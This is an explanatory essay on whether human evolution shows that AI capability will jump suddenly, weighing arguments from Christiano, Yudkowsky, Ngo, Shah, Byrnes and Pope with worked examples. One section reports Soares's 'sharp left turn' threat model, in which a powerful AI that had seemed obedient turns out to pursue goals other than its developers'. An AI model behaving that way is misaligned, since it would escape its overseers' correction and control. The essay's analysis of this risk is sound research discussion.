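Selection pressures can also shift, so a trait that has long been under little selection may suddenly start to change quickly. Christiano thinks something similar often happens within a single AI training run, but not across the whole field, because developers want useful systems now and will still want them next year.

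One objection is that selection always raises fitness, and taking over the world was surely good for human fitness. Christiano answers that selection has no foresight and barely rewards individuals for passing on knowledge that helps their group. So the traits that selection favours change gradually, while an animal's other traits can change abruptly. Likewise, features of technology that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly.

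In *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Scott Alexander compares the jump from apes to humans to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its products keep improving, but it sells almost none until the chief executive notices and hires some salespeople. Sales then reach millions overnight, and from outside the company seems to have gained a vast new ability. A firm that cared about profit would never have left that gap, and Christiano expects competition to keep AI developers from leaving such gaps.

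AI Impacts predicts from its own version of the argument that someone optimising for human-like success should be able to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat less capable. Christiano went further on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he called it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both. On this view, AI would become very useful well before it matched humans in general, and it would not spend a long time being as useless to an employer as a chimpanzee.

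### A worked example

Suppose a trait gains 0.02 per step for 95 steps as a by-product of selection on something else, reaching 1.9. Then the animals' way of life changes, selection begins to act on the trait directly, and it gains 1.0 per step for five steps, reaching 6.9. Nearly three-quarters of the rise happens in the last 5% of the time. Anyone who assumed that selection on the trait had been constant would wrongly conclude that the trait tends to leap once it passes 1.9.

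If selection acts on the trait directly from the start, the trait gains 1.0 per step, rises in a straight line, and passes 6.9 on the seventh step. The leap in the first history therefore came entirely from the change in selection.

The example shows that Christiano's explanation could work, but not that it describes real hominins. Selection on the trait becomes fifty times stronger in the example, and the fossils show no increase that clear. Püschel and colleagues found that the strength of selection on hominin brains varied, which fits his explanation. But primate brains had been growing under a driven trend for more than 55 million years, so selection was already acting on brain size before hominins appeared.

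The ability to learn from others is better evidence for Christiano's view. Herrmann and colleagues found that toddlers were no better than chimpanzees at physical puzzles but far better at copying a demonstration. Apes seem to have gained little from this sort of ability, since there was little worth copying.

### How much can the human leap prove?

Christiano also argues that the human leap could be only limited evidence about intelligence, even if nobody can show that selection changed. Intelligence is "jumpy" if ability leaps at some point even under a steady push, and "smooth" if it doesn't. We would expect the human leap if intelligence is jumpy, but also if it is smooth and selection changed in the way Christiano describes.

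Suppose that, if intelligence is smooth, there is a probability of 0.3 that selection changed in that way. Then smooth intelligence gives the leap a probability of at least 0.3. Jumpy intelligence gives it a probability of at most 1. So the leap can favour jumpy intelligence over smooth by no more than

1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 to 1

Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of jumpy intelligence, a probability of 20%, should end with odds of at most 0.83 to 1, or 45%. The result depends heavily on how likely Christiano's story was in the first place:

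| Probability of Christiano's story if intelligence is smooth | Most that the leap can multiply the odds | Highest probability of jumpy intelligence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 22% |

The calculation assumes that Christiano's story, if true, was certain to produce a leap as sharp as the real one. If the chance was only one half, the 0.3 falls to 0.15, the limit doubles to 6.7, and the final probability can reach 63%.

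Yudkowsky replies that theories built to excuse a few awkward facts often have low prior probabilities. This is a fair warning, because people who know that a leap happened will find explanations of it more natural than they would have beforehand. The remedy is to estimate the prior from evidence other than the leap, such as skulls, experiments on apes and children, and models of how culture spreads. That evidence makes a prior of 0.3 look cautious, because it gives good reason to think that selection changed and some reason to think that it had neglected learning from others, though nobody knows by how much.

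### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts much of Christiano's historical account. He says that neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved under selection for general ability, so we should expect general ability to grow at least somewhat differently when people aim for it.

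He denies that this makes the human case uninformative. Building a nuclear power plant requires mastery of physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our ancestors never needed. Selection favoured brains that were good at chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and the same brains turned out to be able to do the rest. This took some inventions but no new biology, so it could happen extremely fast by evolutionary standards.

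Natural selection works by adding genes, and there was time to add only a few on the way from apes to people. Each gene in the ape had spread because it was good for living as an ape. If so many new abilities arrived together, some small addition to an ape-like design must be able to produce them. Yudkowsky says that in the space of possible minds "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He thinks this is a fact about minds that holds whatever selection was favouring when it found the bump. He adds that evolution passed through no animal that was 95% as general as a human and had 10% of the impact, and he attributes this to how the underlying machinery works rather than to a lack of selection.

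Yudkowsky puts more weight on the human case here than it had in some earlier statements. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes an earlier statement that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests a critical threshold". By 2021 he thought hominin history shows, or very strongly hints, that a mind can gain large groups of abilities at once.

Christiano himself argues that a small change to an ape can bring a very large gain. The disagreement is over whether the same change would have been worth making earlier, to a much weaker mind. Suppose the missing piece multiplies an animal's ability by ten. If selection doesn't add it until ability reaches 50, ability jumps to 500. A breeder who wanted ability from the start would have added it at 1, raising ability only to 10, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the piece does nothing until ability reaches 40, even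 that breeder gains nothing by adding it sooner, and ability still jumps from 40 to 400.

We can't tell from fossils which of these is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees already have most of the parts, including perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection made a human. If reflection is useless until the other parts are in place, he is right to expect a leap. But he doesn't show that it is, and a little reflection might well help a simpler animal a little.

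He finds it very plausible that AI will become general while it is still cruder than a chimpanzee's brain, as Christiano expects, but he argues that this wouldn't slow things down much. Developers could give a newly general AI a hundred times as much computing power, whereas a newly general hominin could not grow a brain a hundred times larger. The AI could also have skills that no early hominin had, such as superhuman Go, which an AI can learn in a day of playing against itself.

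A sudden increase in computing power is a serious reason to expect fast AI progress, but this argument no longer depends on the apes. It would hold equally well if human evolution had been perfectly smooth. Forecasters can examine it by looking at how much computing power developers already use. AI Impacts does this when discussing a related argument, that brains like ours show how much can be gained from scale alone. If more hardware brings outsized gains and is cheap to add, developers will already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reaches any given level. A leap would therefore require a sudden opportunity to use more.

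Differences between people also support the argument from scale. Brain size is correlated with intelligence, and modest differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some abilities, such as inventing new theories in physics. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was far better than most people at creating technology. Christiano replied that his argument applies here too, but more weakly, because selection has come closer to favouring technical ability in humans than it ever did in chimpanzees.

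Before taking these arguments more seriously, AI Impacts would want to know whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of thinking, and whether selection could have been improving those abilities indirectly. It would also want to know how much of human success comes from individual ability and how much from sharing discoveries. The experiments on toddlers only begin to answer the first question.

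### Is smoothness a fair default?

Yudkowsky's other complaint is that Christiano has no model of how intelligence works. Christiano sets the human case aside because it differs from AI development, then goes back to expecting smooth progress. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because the difference between evolution and engineering shows only that AI progress might follow a different curve, not that the curve will be smooth. He thinks Christiano is predicting a particular curve, with years of widespread economic benefit before any very general AI appears, and treating it as though it needs no defence. Yudkowsky says that he at least tried, in his 2013 paper, to work out what hominin history implies about the returns to intelligence.

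He offers counterexamples to the idea that something slightly worse always comes first and is nearly as useful:

- The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a precursor an hour earlier that was almost large enough, and that produced almost no power.
- Nobody launched a digital currency the year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.
- No chimpanzee can drive a car with ten times as many accidents as a human driver, although driving seems to depend mostly on sight and movement.

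The objection is partly right. If Christiano had only explained away the human case, we wouldn't know what to expect. But he also gives a reason to expect gradual progress by default. Many people compete to make most valuable things, and a slightly worse version is usually easier to make, so someone usually makes it first. This kind of competition was absent from human evolution, and we can test the claim against the record of past technologies.

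In a second conversation that month, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about that record. Christiano expects AI to develop like computers, cars, aeroplanes or solar panels, and regards nuclear weapons as the most extreme plausible case. He thinks big jumps are rare, and become much rarer as a technology grows important and attracts money. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could as easily have picked the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano answered that it had to become much better before it mattered, and that as it improved, flying became an industry with steady progress. He added that very few people were working on flight in 1903 for the same reason that the first aeroplane had little effect.

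*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reports that AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain such events, so ten in 38 overstates how common they are. Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and estimated a rate of about 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the right figure for AI could be as low as 5%, before allowing for the chance that this way of reasoning is wrong.

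Many of the discontinuities were in measures that few people cared about. The Paris Gun, which Germany built in the First World War to shell Paris from far away, sent its projectiles six times higher than any earlier man-made object, but it achieved little as a weapon. Other discontinuities occurred when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes were faster than ships long before they could cross the Atlantic nonstop, so the first one to do it cut the record time sharply. The threshold cases are the better parallel to Yudkowsky's view of the human brain, because progress brought no gain on the measure until it reached a minimum ability.

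These rates can serve as starting points in Christiano's calculation, though a jump in a technological trend is only a rough stand-in for a jump in intelligence. Someone who accepts the limit of 3.3 to 1 ends at no more than 51% if they start at 24%, and no more than 15% if they start at 5%. The starting point therefore matters more than the evidence from apes. This supports Yudkowsky's view that Christiano's case depends heavily on its default, but it also means the human leap can do little to settle the matter.

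### Cliffs in the landscape

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by tristanm, treats evolution as a search across a landscape in which each point is a possible design and the height is how well that design performs. Evolution moves in small steps because offspring differ only slightly from their parents. The usual method of training neural networks also moves in small steps. A search like this can gain a lot of height suddenly only where the landscape is steep, so tristanm concludes from the human leap that the landscape of intelligence has cliffs.

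He then argues that aiming at intelligence should make cliffs more common. A method that always moves in the direction of greatest improvement in intelligence tends toward steep ground, which a search for something else is less likely to reach. By this argument, if evolution came upon a cliff without aiming at intelligence, engineers who do aim at it should come upon more of them.

A second version of the worked example shows what is at stake. Suppose selection favoured an underlying feature of the brain steadily, and raised it by 0.02 per step for 100 steps. Ability equals this feature up to 1.9, but beyond that point every further 0.02 adds 1.0 to ability. After 95 steps ability is at 1.9 and after 100 it is at 6.9, exactly as in the version where selection changed late. The records of the two histories would be identical. Now let engineers take over in each case and push fifty times as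 hard, by 1.0 per step from the start:

| Step | Ability if selection had changed late | Ability if there is a cliff at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 56.9 |

If there is a cliff, pushing harder makes the jump earlier and larger, so two histories that leave the same record lead to opposite forecasts.

Tristanm therefore infers too much from small steps. A rapid rise in ability could mean that the landscape was steep or that selection had begun to favour ability. One commenter on the post notes that if evolution was wandering until recently and then started to favour intelligence, recent progress could be continuous but fast on an evolutionary timescale. The commenter concludes that we can learn little from evolution either way. Tristanm partly agrees. He says that it is easy to construct landscapes in which aiming directly at intelligence gives gradual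 progress and aiming elsewhere gives a leap, and that we know too little to say which kind we live in. He still counts the human case as small but positive evidence for sudden progress.

Christiano's calculation leads to roughly the same conclusion, because a limit of 3.3 to 1 leaves room for some update. The two arguments differ on how large the update should be and on whether aiming at intelligence makes cliffs more likely. Tristanm adds that AI researchers mostly aim at stand-ins for intelligence, not intelligence itself, which would weaken Christiano's contrast between engineers and evolution.

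### Why do other animals have so little culture?

Ngo tested Christiano's argument by asking what it implies about animals. He focused on the ability to accumulate culture, partly because intellectual work depends heavily on building on what others know, and partly because a primitive form of culture is easier to describe than a primitive form of science.

Ngo divides the abilities behind human intelligence into general ones such as memory and abstraction, social ones such as reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social abilities and very poor at the cultural ones. No other animal has even a simple language, although parrots have no trouble forming words. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* he weighs three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the main one:

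| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without near-human general and social abilities | 40% | Culture suddenly becomes valuable once other abilities are good enough, so AI could also improve suddenly |
| Selection does not directly favour the skills | 45% | The human leap came from a change in selection, as Christiano says |
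| The skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | New skills could come quickly once their prerequisites are in place, even if developers always aim at usefulness |

On these numbers, there is a 55% chance that the main explanation favours a leap in AI. To support the view that culture is useful only to capable animals, Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work on copying accuracy and Dunbar's work on group size, since culture may be worth more in a larger group. To support the view that selection neglected culture, he says it is quite plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection for culture would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

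The breeder's equation suggests why. Three thousand years is about 120 chimpanzee generations. If heritability were 0.4 and breeders always chose parents one standard deviation above average, the trait would rise by 0.4 standard deviations each generation, for a total of 48. Real populations would run out of useful variation long before that, but wild chimpanzees have had more than six million years since their lineage split from ours and have gained very little. Either nothing was selecting for culture in them, or something that breeding could not easily remove stood in the way.

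Ngo looked for other leaps that evolution seems to have missed for a long time. The origin of many-celled bodies and the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period might qualify. Invasive species and runaway sexual selection also produce sudden change, but he thinks these are better described as changes in what selection favours than as sudden, large gains in fitness in the same surroundings. An invasive species is still a useful comparison, because it can take over a continent with the same genes it had at home. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also explains the human leap without a leap in brain design. Nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die, and humans pulled ahead when culture began to preserve what people learned.

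### Was evolution "dumb" or was it "not trying"?

Christiano's reply needs two premises, and Ngo estimated the probability of each. He gave 50% to the claim that there are simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture. Because research fields sometimes overlook good ideas for years, he gave 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

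One reader multiplied the probabilities of the two claims. If the claims are independent, there is a 15% chance that both are true and an 85% chance that Christiano's argument fails, yet Ngo said he had moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that after several layers of argument he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing. Even if Christiano's argument fails, the human leap is only one piece of evidence that intelligence increases in jumps, and it comes from a process unlike engineering.

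Shah objected to the premise about chimpanzees, saying that of course there are simple changes that would make them better at culture, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. Ngo explained that he meant changes that could come from a relatively short period of medium-strength selection for culture, say 100,000 years, which is less than a fiftieth of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Another reader pointed out that a "yes" to the original question seems to help Yudkowsky, because if simple changes bring large gains, AI researchers might come upon one at any moment. With Ngo's explanation, the premise makes sense as part of Christiano's case, because selection could easily have produced the changes but wasn't favoring them.

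Ngo had called this an oversight by evolution, and Shah thought that was the wrong word. Shah said Christiano's point is that "evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He gave the example of a student who wants to become a great physicist. After years of physics, the student needs some abstract algebra and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The student's skill at algebra would jump suddenly, but their skill at physics would not. It would be odd to say that the student had overlooked algebra or taken a strange route to it, because they were never trying to learn it. Shah would prefer to drop words such as "trying" and "dumb" and talk only about what selection does and doesn't favour.

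Ngo answered that these are two descriptions of the same thing. Culture turned out to be very good for fitness, so one can say either that evolution was not optimising for culture or that it was optimising for fitness badly. Shah accepted that the second description is not false but thought it useless for prediction, just as it would be useless to say the student had always been working toward algebra.

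Whether we describe evolution as dumb or as not selecting for intelligence affects the argument about AI. If evolution was dumb, Ngo can ask whether people will be dumb too. Researchers may miss a breakthrough for a long time while other resources accumulate, so its eventual discovery could have a sudden effect. If evolution was merely not selecting for intelligence, this question is irrelevant. Shah said he would expect continuous progress even from people who optimised as poorly as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness. He also doubted that stupidity leads to leaps, since nuclear weapons came from a deep new insight, and people who understand more are more likely to have such insights.

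Shah's reading of Christiano is more convincing, but Ngo's worry still stands. Christiano expects developers to pick up each useful change soon after it becomes possible. Even developers who aim at usefulness could fail to do this, for instance by ignoring a promising method, and leave a gap that someone could close suddenly. Shah is right that this gap would differ from the one in evolution, but closing it would produce the same kind of jump on a graph of progress.

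Shah also asked Ngo what "useful" means, and Ngo said he meant useful for reproductive fitness. But if an individual monkey with a little more culture has more offspring because of it, then selection favours culture by definition. So selection will before long favour any skill that is useful to individuals in this sense, unless the useful mutations never arise. This makes Ngo's 40% and 45% explanations hard to tell apart. They differ only if "useful" means useful to a group or to distant descendants, which selection mostly does not act on. Christiano's claim is also clearest with that meaning.

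### Disagreements about words and about facts

Several of these disputes would disappear if everyone used the same words. One is whether evolution was dumb or not trying, so far as the question concerns the past. Another was what counts as a "simple change", until Ngo put a figure of 100,000 years on it.

The terms "slow" and "fast" cause more trouble. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely quick, so Ngo would rather call both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's fast and compare them with the view that AI will only speed up economic growth somewhat. Ajeya Cotra noticed during the 2021 conversation that the two views overlapped. Yudkowsky allowed that the move from subhuman to superhuman AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano expected roughly the upper end of that range.

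Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to improve itself explosively in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves about once a year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate the two-year version would arrive some 13 years earlier and would have transformed the world long before the two-hour version appeared. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such an orderly sequence and says that "we observed this jumpiness with hominids". Future AI systems could settle this factual dispute.

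A related dispute is about how one process overtakes another. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it does research about as fast as they do. He compares this to cultural evolution, which should have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were equally fast. At that moment the total speed would only have doubled, so there would have been no sudden jump. Yudkowsky asks when in hominin history this happened, and doubts that anyone could measure it.

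Yudkowsky also thinks that "gradual" means little when the timescales differ. Over the last 10,000 years, people went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being just able to build AI, which he calls an eyeblink in evolutionary time. He suggests that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month. Scaling the six or seven million years since the split with chimpanzees down to the 70 years since AI research began gives a similar figure, with 10,000 years becoming about 40 days. But there is no reason to expect the two histories to have the same proportions, so this is an illustration, not an estimate.

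In the conversation published by Christiano and colleagues, he said that a critical last part of the hominin leap came when people began to increase their own food supply instead of living on what the savanna provided. That part came with farming and needed no new brain design. It is evidence that a species can cross a threshold when its abilities start to feed back into its resources, and something like that could happen with AI. But Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano needs the claim that a small change in a mind's design greatly increases what the mind can do, and the rise of farming is not evidence for that.

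The main factual question left is whether the abilities that set humans apart would have helped much simpler animals if anything had been selecting for them. To answer it, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys, choosing in each generation those that seem to be making the most progress toward a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Ngo thinks Christiano would expect their rise to be much smoother than ours, and Shah agrees, provided that the breeders can reward early signs of intelligence and culture along the way. Ngo leans slightly toward thinking it would look much the same as ours.

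## What in AI development corresponds to evolution?

The breeders in Ngo's thought experiment know what they want and can judge every monkey by it. Christiano thinks AI developers are in much the same position, because they judge their systems by usefulness. But developers create a modern AI system by starting an automatic process rather than by building it part by part. That process follows a numerical score, which may or may not reflect what the developers want. So whether AI development is "aimed" depends on which part of it we compare with evolution.

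### An outer search and what it finds

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers give it examples and score its answers. Gradient descent then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would have altered the score, and adjusts them all slightly to improve the score. After many rounds the network does well at the task, usually without anyone knowing how it does so.

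In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, describes training as an outer algorithm that edits an inner one. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is gradient descent, and the inner algorithm is the resulting player, which looks at the screen and picks moves. Natural selection was also an outer algorithm, and it edited brains through genes. Some writers on AI safety infer that engineers will get human-level AI the same way, by running a huge search that produces a mind.

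Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, because the comparison holds only under three conditions. An automatic search has to find the inner algorithm. The search has to do most of the design work, and not merely adjust a few settings in a design that people understand. And the inner algorithm has to work alone afterwards, as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for evolution to produce cleverer descendants. Byrnes prefers a comparison in which evolution doesn't appear:

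| In people | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write to train and run the network |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained network behaves |

Byrnes gives a practical reason to expect engineers to take evolution's place in AI development. A new learning algorithm might need weeks or months to show whether it can produce a mind. If each trial took a month, a search that needed 10,000 trials in succession would last more than 800 years. Programmers would instead study each result, guess what went wrong and rewrite the code. Automatic search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take much more compute to run but rest on a few simple principles, and people wrote all the well-known ones.

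Language models are a partial exception. A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. The rules it uses to do this came from gradient descent, not from programmers. Byrnes mentioned this case in 2021 but thought in-context learning was not enough by itself to produce a general mind.

Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares a training run to evolution and in-context learning to a human lifetime. A model is trained on several orders of magnitude more text than any person will ever read, so training looks very inefficient compared with childhood, but not compared with billions of years of evolution. Buckman notes that the comparison is imperfect, because large models have more parameters than human DNA can store and begin a conversation with far more knowledge than a newborn has.

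Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, took a middle position in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He called the first stage of training, in which a model learns from internet text, "crappy evolution", but said that nobody is really training AI by evolution. In his view, the network picks up knowledge during that stage and, separately, develops circuits for learning from whatever input it is given.

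The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to specify the more than 100 trillion connections in the brain's outer layer, so people must learn nearly everything they know after birth. A training run therefore corresponds partly to evolution and in large part to childhood learning, and neither Byrnes's comparison nor Buckman's fits it completely.

### Who holds the aim

| What we compare with evolution | What it chooses among | Who or what holds the aim |
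|---|---|---|
| The research community | Methods and finished systems | Developers and customers, who want useful systems |
| A single training run | Values of the parameters | The developers, though the run follows only the score they chose |
| Nothing, since engineers write the learning algorithm | Not applicable | The engineers, who also choose what to reward |

Christiano's argument is about the research community, so a sudden jump in the usefulness of the best available systems would refute it, but a model suddenly learning to add halfway through training would not. Likewise, developers wanting useful systems doesn't show that a particular training run pushes toward usefulness.

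No one oversaw natural selection the way researchers oversee AI development, so no one could notice that apes were bad at teaching and change what was selected for. AI developers can make this kind of change, but only if they see which ability is missing and have some way to train it.

### Training on proxies

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo doubts that developers will always train directly for the abilities they want. Training mostly determines how modern networks work, while people contribute high-level ideas, and people may be unable to express what they want in a form the training process can use. Good feedback may be too hard to give, or the right training environment too hard to build. Developers would then train on a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for the ability they want, and hope that the skill carries over. Ngo calls this mismatch "capabilities misspecification"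 and thinks training could then neglect important abilities for many of the same reasons that evolution did.

Next-word prediction is the best-known proxy. Developers show a model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next word. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of words.

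Suppose one word in a million is the answer to a sum in arithmetic (these numbers are invented). A model that learns to add raises its probability for those answers from 0.1% to 90%. The penalty on each answer falls by ln(900), about 6.8, so the average penalty over all words falls by 0.0000068. If the same model instead improved its guesses for common words slightly, from 50% to 51% on one word in ten, the average would fall by about 0.002, nearly 300 times as much. Developers care far more about arithmetic, but the score reflects how often an ability helps to predict text, not how valuable the ability is.

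A neglected ability can still improve as a by-product of other training. Gradient descent can also improve both skills at once if the network has enough capacity. But the pressure to improve at arithmetic is weak until developers train it specifically, and then the skill may improve quickly. Christiano explains the human leap by the same kind of change in selection pressure.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, lets developers aim more directly. It works best where a computer can check the answer. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the examples of chess, programming problems with tests, and formal mathematics, where software can verify every step of a proof. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics. But no program can reliably check whether a military strategy, a legal argument or a business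 plan is good, so developers reward success on checkable problems and hope the improvement carries over to the others.

Byrnes reports that OpenAI's o1, an early case from late 2024, improved on new problems in science and mathematics but apparently not in fields such as poetry, where he had heard that it got slightly worse. One model is weak evidence about how far the gains from such training spread, but it does show that developers wanting general ability doesn't mean that training rewards it.

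Whole research communities can also miss things. Ngo recalls that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. He also suspects that someone who had never seen culture would not have predicted that it would help chimpanzees enormously.

How much a late discovery matters depends on how ideas combine with computing power. If their contributions to performance add, an idea worth 10 units adds 10 whenever it arrives. If they multiply, an idea that doubles performance adds 10 units when computing power alone provides 10, and 1,000 when it provides 1,000. Ngo guesses that AI was closer to the first case when researchers built knowledge of each task into their programs, and has since moved toward the second.

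Two things weaken Ngo's worry. First, people can do the parts of a job that an AI does badly, so a system with a serious gap can still be useful, and its usefulness need not jump when the gap closes. An animal has no such helper. Ngo grants this point. Second, developers have a working example of general intelligence to copy from, so they know that language and teaching are worth having. The oversights that remain likely are those that nobody would recognise by looking at people.

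### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI compares evolution to a single training run in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some team will train an AI whose skills begin to extend far beyond what it practised, until it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks the AI probably won't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

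Soares expects that the AI's alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended, will not extend in the same way. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training pushes a capable AI toward good reasoning. No equally strong pressure pushes it toward the developers' goals. An AI that had seemed obedient would then turn out to be disobedient just as it became powerful, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn".

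When people object that a slightly weaker AI in other hands would come first and keep the new one in check, Soares points to human evolution. Continuous natural selection produced a species that broke sharply with earlier trends in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists common replies, including that selection was a poor optimiser and that the human advantage was really culture, but does not argue them there. The prediction of a sudden gain in ability therefore relies heavily on the history of one species, and culture is a serious rival explanation for that history.

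### When learning stopped dying

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, develops this rival explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they began passing on what they learned to later generations.

Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These inputs are guesses, and equating one brain update with one generation of selection is crude, though Pope thinks it understates the brain. The conclusion holds as long as the gap was very large, which it surely was.

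On this account brains became better learners smoothly, and the leap came when their learning stopped going to waste.

AI training has no comparable waste. To copy how humans evolved, a developer would have to train a network for billions of steps, make one small change to its starting design, delete everything it had learned, and repeat. Pope notes that developers instead use most of their computing power on one large run and keep the result. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

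Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks a little like death between generations. But if the biggest run grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the biggest runs of all previous years add up to about 29% of the newest one. Saving all that work would help, but by far less than 100,000-fold.

When Karpathy heard Pope's argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he answered "yes and no". He said language models did not yet have anything like their own culture, since they did not write books for other models to read and build on. He added that a model started each conversation from the same point, without the process by which people seem to turn a day's experience into lasting memory during sleep.

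If a conversation corresponds to a lifetime, as in Buckman's comparison, what a model works out in it is lost at the end unless someone saves it or trains on the transcript. Pope has shown that little learning is lost during training, but a great deal may still be lost afterwards, when millions of people use the same model. A method that let all of a model's copies pool what they learn could bring a sudden gain, though nobody has shown how large.

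Byrnes objects that Pope considers only how ideas pass between minds, when progress also requires minds that can tell good ideas from bad ones and keep building on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and people built the subject for centuries without software to check their proofs. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that current models could not make this kind of progress to any significant degree, partly because they could not remove a mistaken belief from their permanent memory. He expects a future AI to do so in every field, and bets that the change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

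Pope accepts that AI could take off quickly, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they gather their own data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, and points out that researchers can study early forms of both. If either does cause a sudden change, the evidence for it will come from AI laboratories rather than from the history of apes.

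### A library that was already there

Early humans had little to learn from one another, and Byrnes points out that AI developers don't face that problem. AI models can learn from a huge stock of human writing, and training them to predict it rewards skill with language from the start.

Learning from what people have already written removes one cause of the human leap. The models of cultural growth that produce a threshold start with almost no skills, and those skills have to survive imperfect copying before the stock can grow. A network with a full library gains something even if it can use the library only a little, and it gains more as it uses the library better. It can also take in within months what people needed thousands of years to work out. The library therefore makes a sudden jump in ability less likely but rapid growth more likely, at least up to the limit of what people have written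 down.

Magnus Vinding goes further in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), arguing that humans made two advances over chimpanzees that no later species or machine can repeat. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one that can express science, and from having no accumulating technology to having a great deal. Future minds may predict the planets' motions more accurately than we do, but they can't again go from having no physics to having it. Vinding adds that these steps happened mostly between early humans and modern ones, through culture, so a better brain alone would not have produced them.

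Vinding uses chess to test the idea that human ability, from beginner to genius, spans a narrow range that AI will soon far exceed. On the Elo scale, which predicts results between players, a beginner scores about 300 and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score about 3,600. By those figures, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. But ratings come from wins and losses, and near-perfect players mostly draw, so the scale may understate differences at the top.

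Vinding's claim about culture is right in one respect, since a step like the invention of writing can happen for the first time only once. But this doesn't rule out other first steps. Minds that can copy themselves exactly, or rewrite their own design, would also be new. His argument is a reason not to expect the same leap again, but it leaves open whether AI will make a different one.

### A narrow genome and billions of parameters

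Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the human leap elsewhere, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), another online supplement to their book, they describe how evolution and AI training differ. All the information that natural selection accumulated about building a human had to fit into three billion DNA bases, which is about 750 megabytes at two bits each, much of it repetitive. Selection on hominins could add only a handful of bits per generation, and each new feature had to take the form of a few genes that influenced how the brain grew.

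Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly with each batch of text. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a network can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection could encode in genes in a thousand generations.

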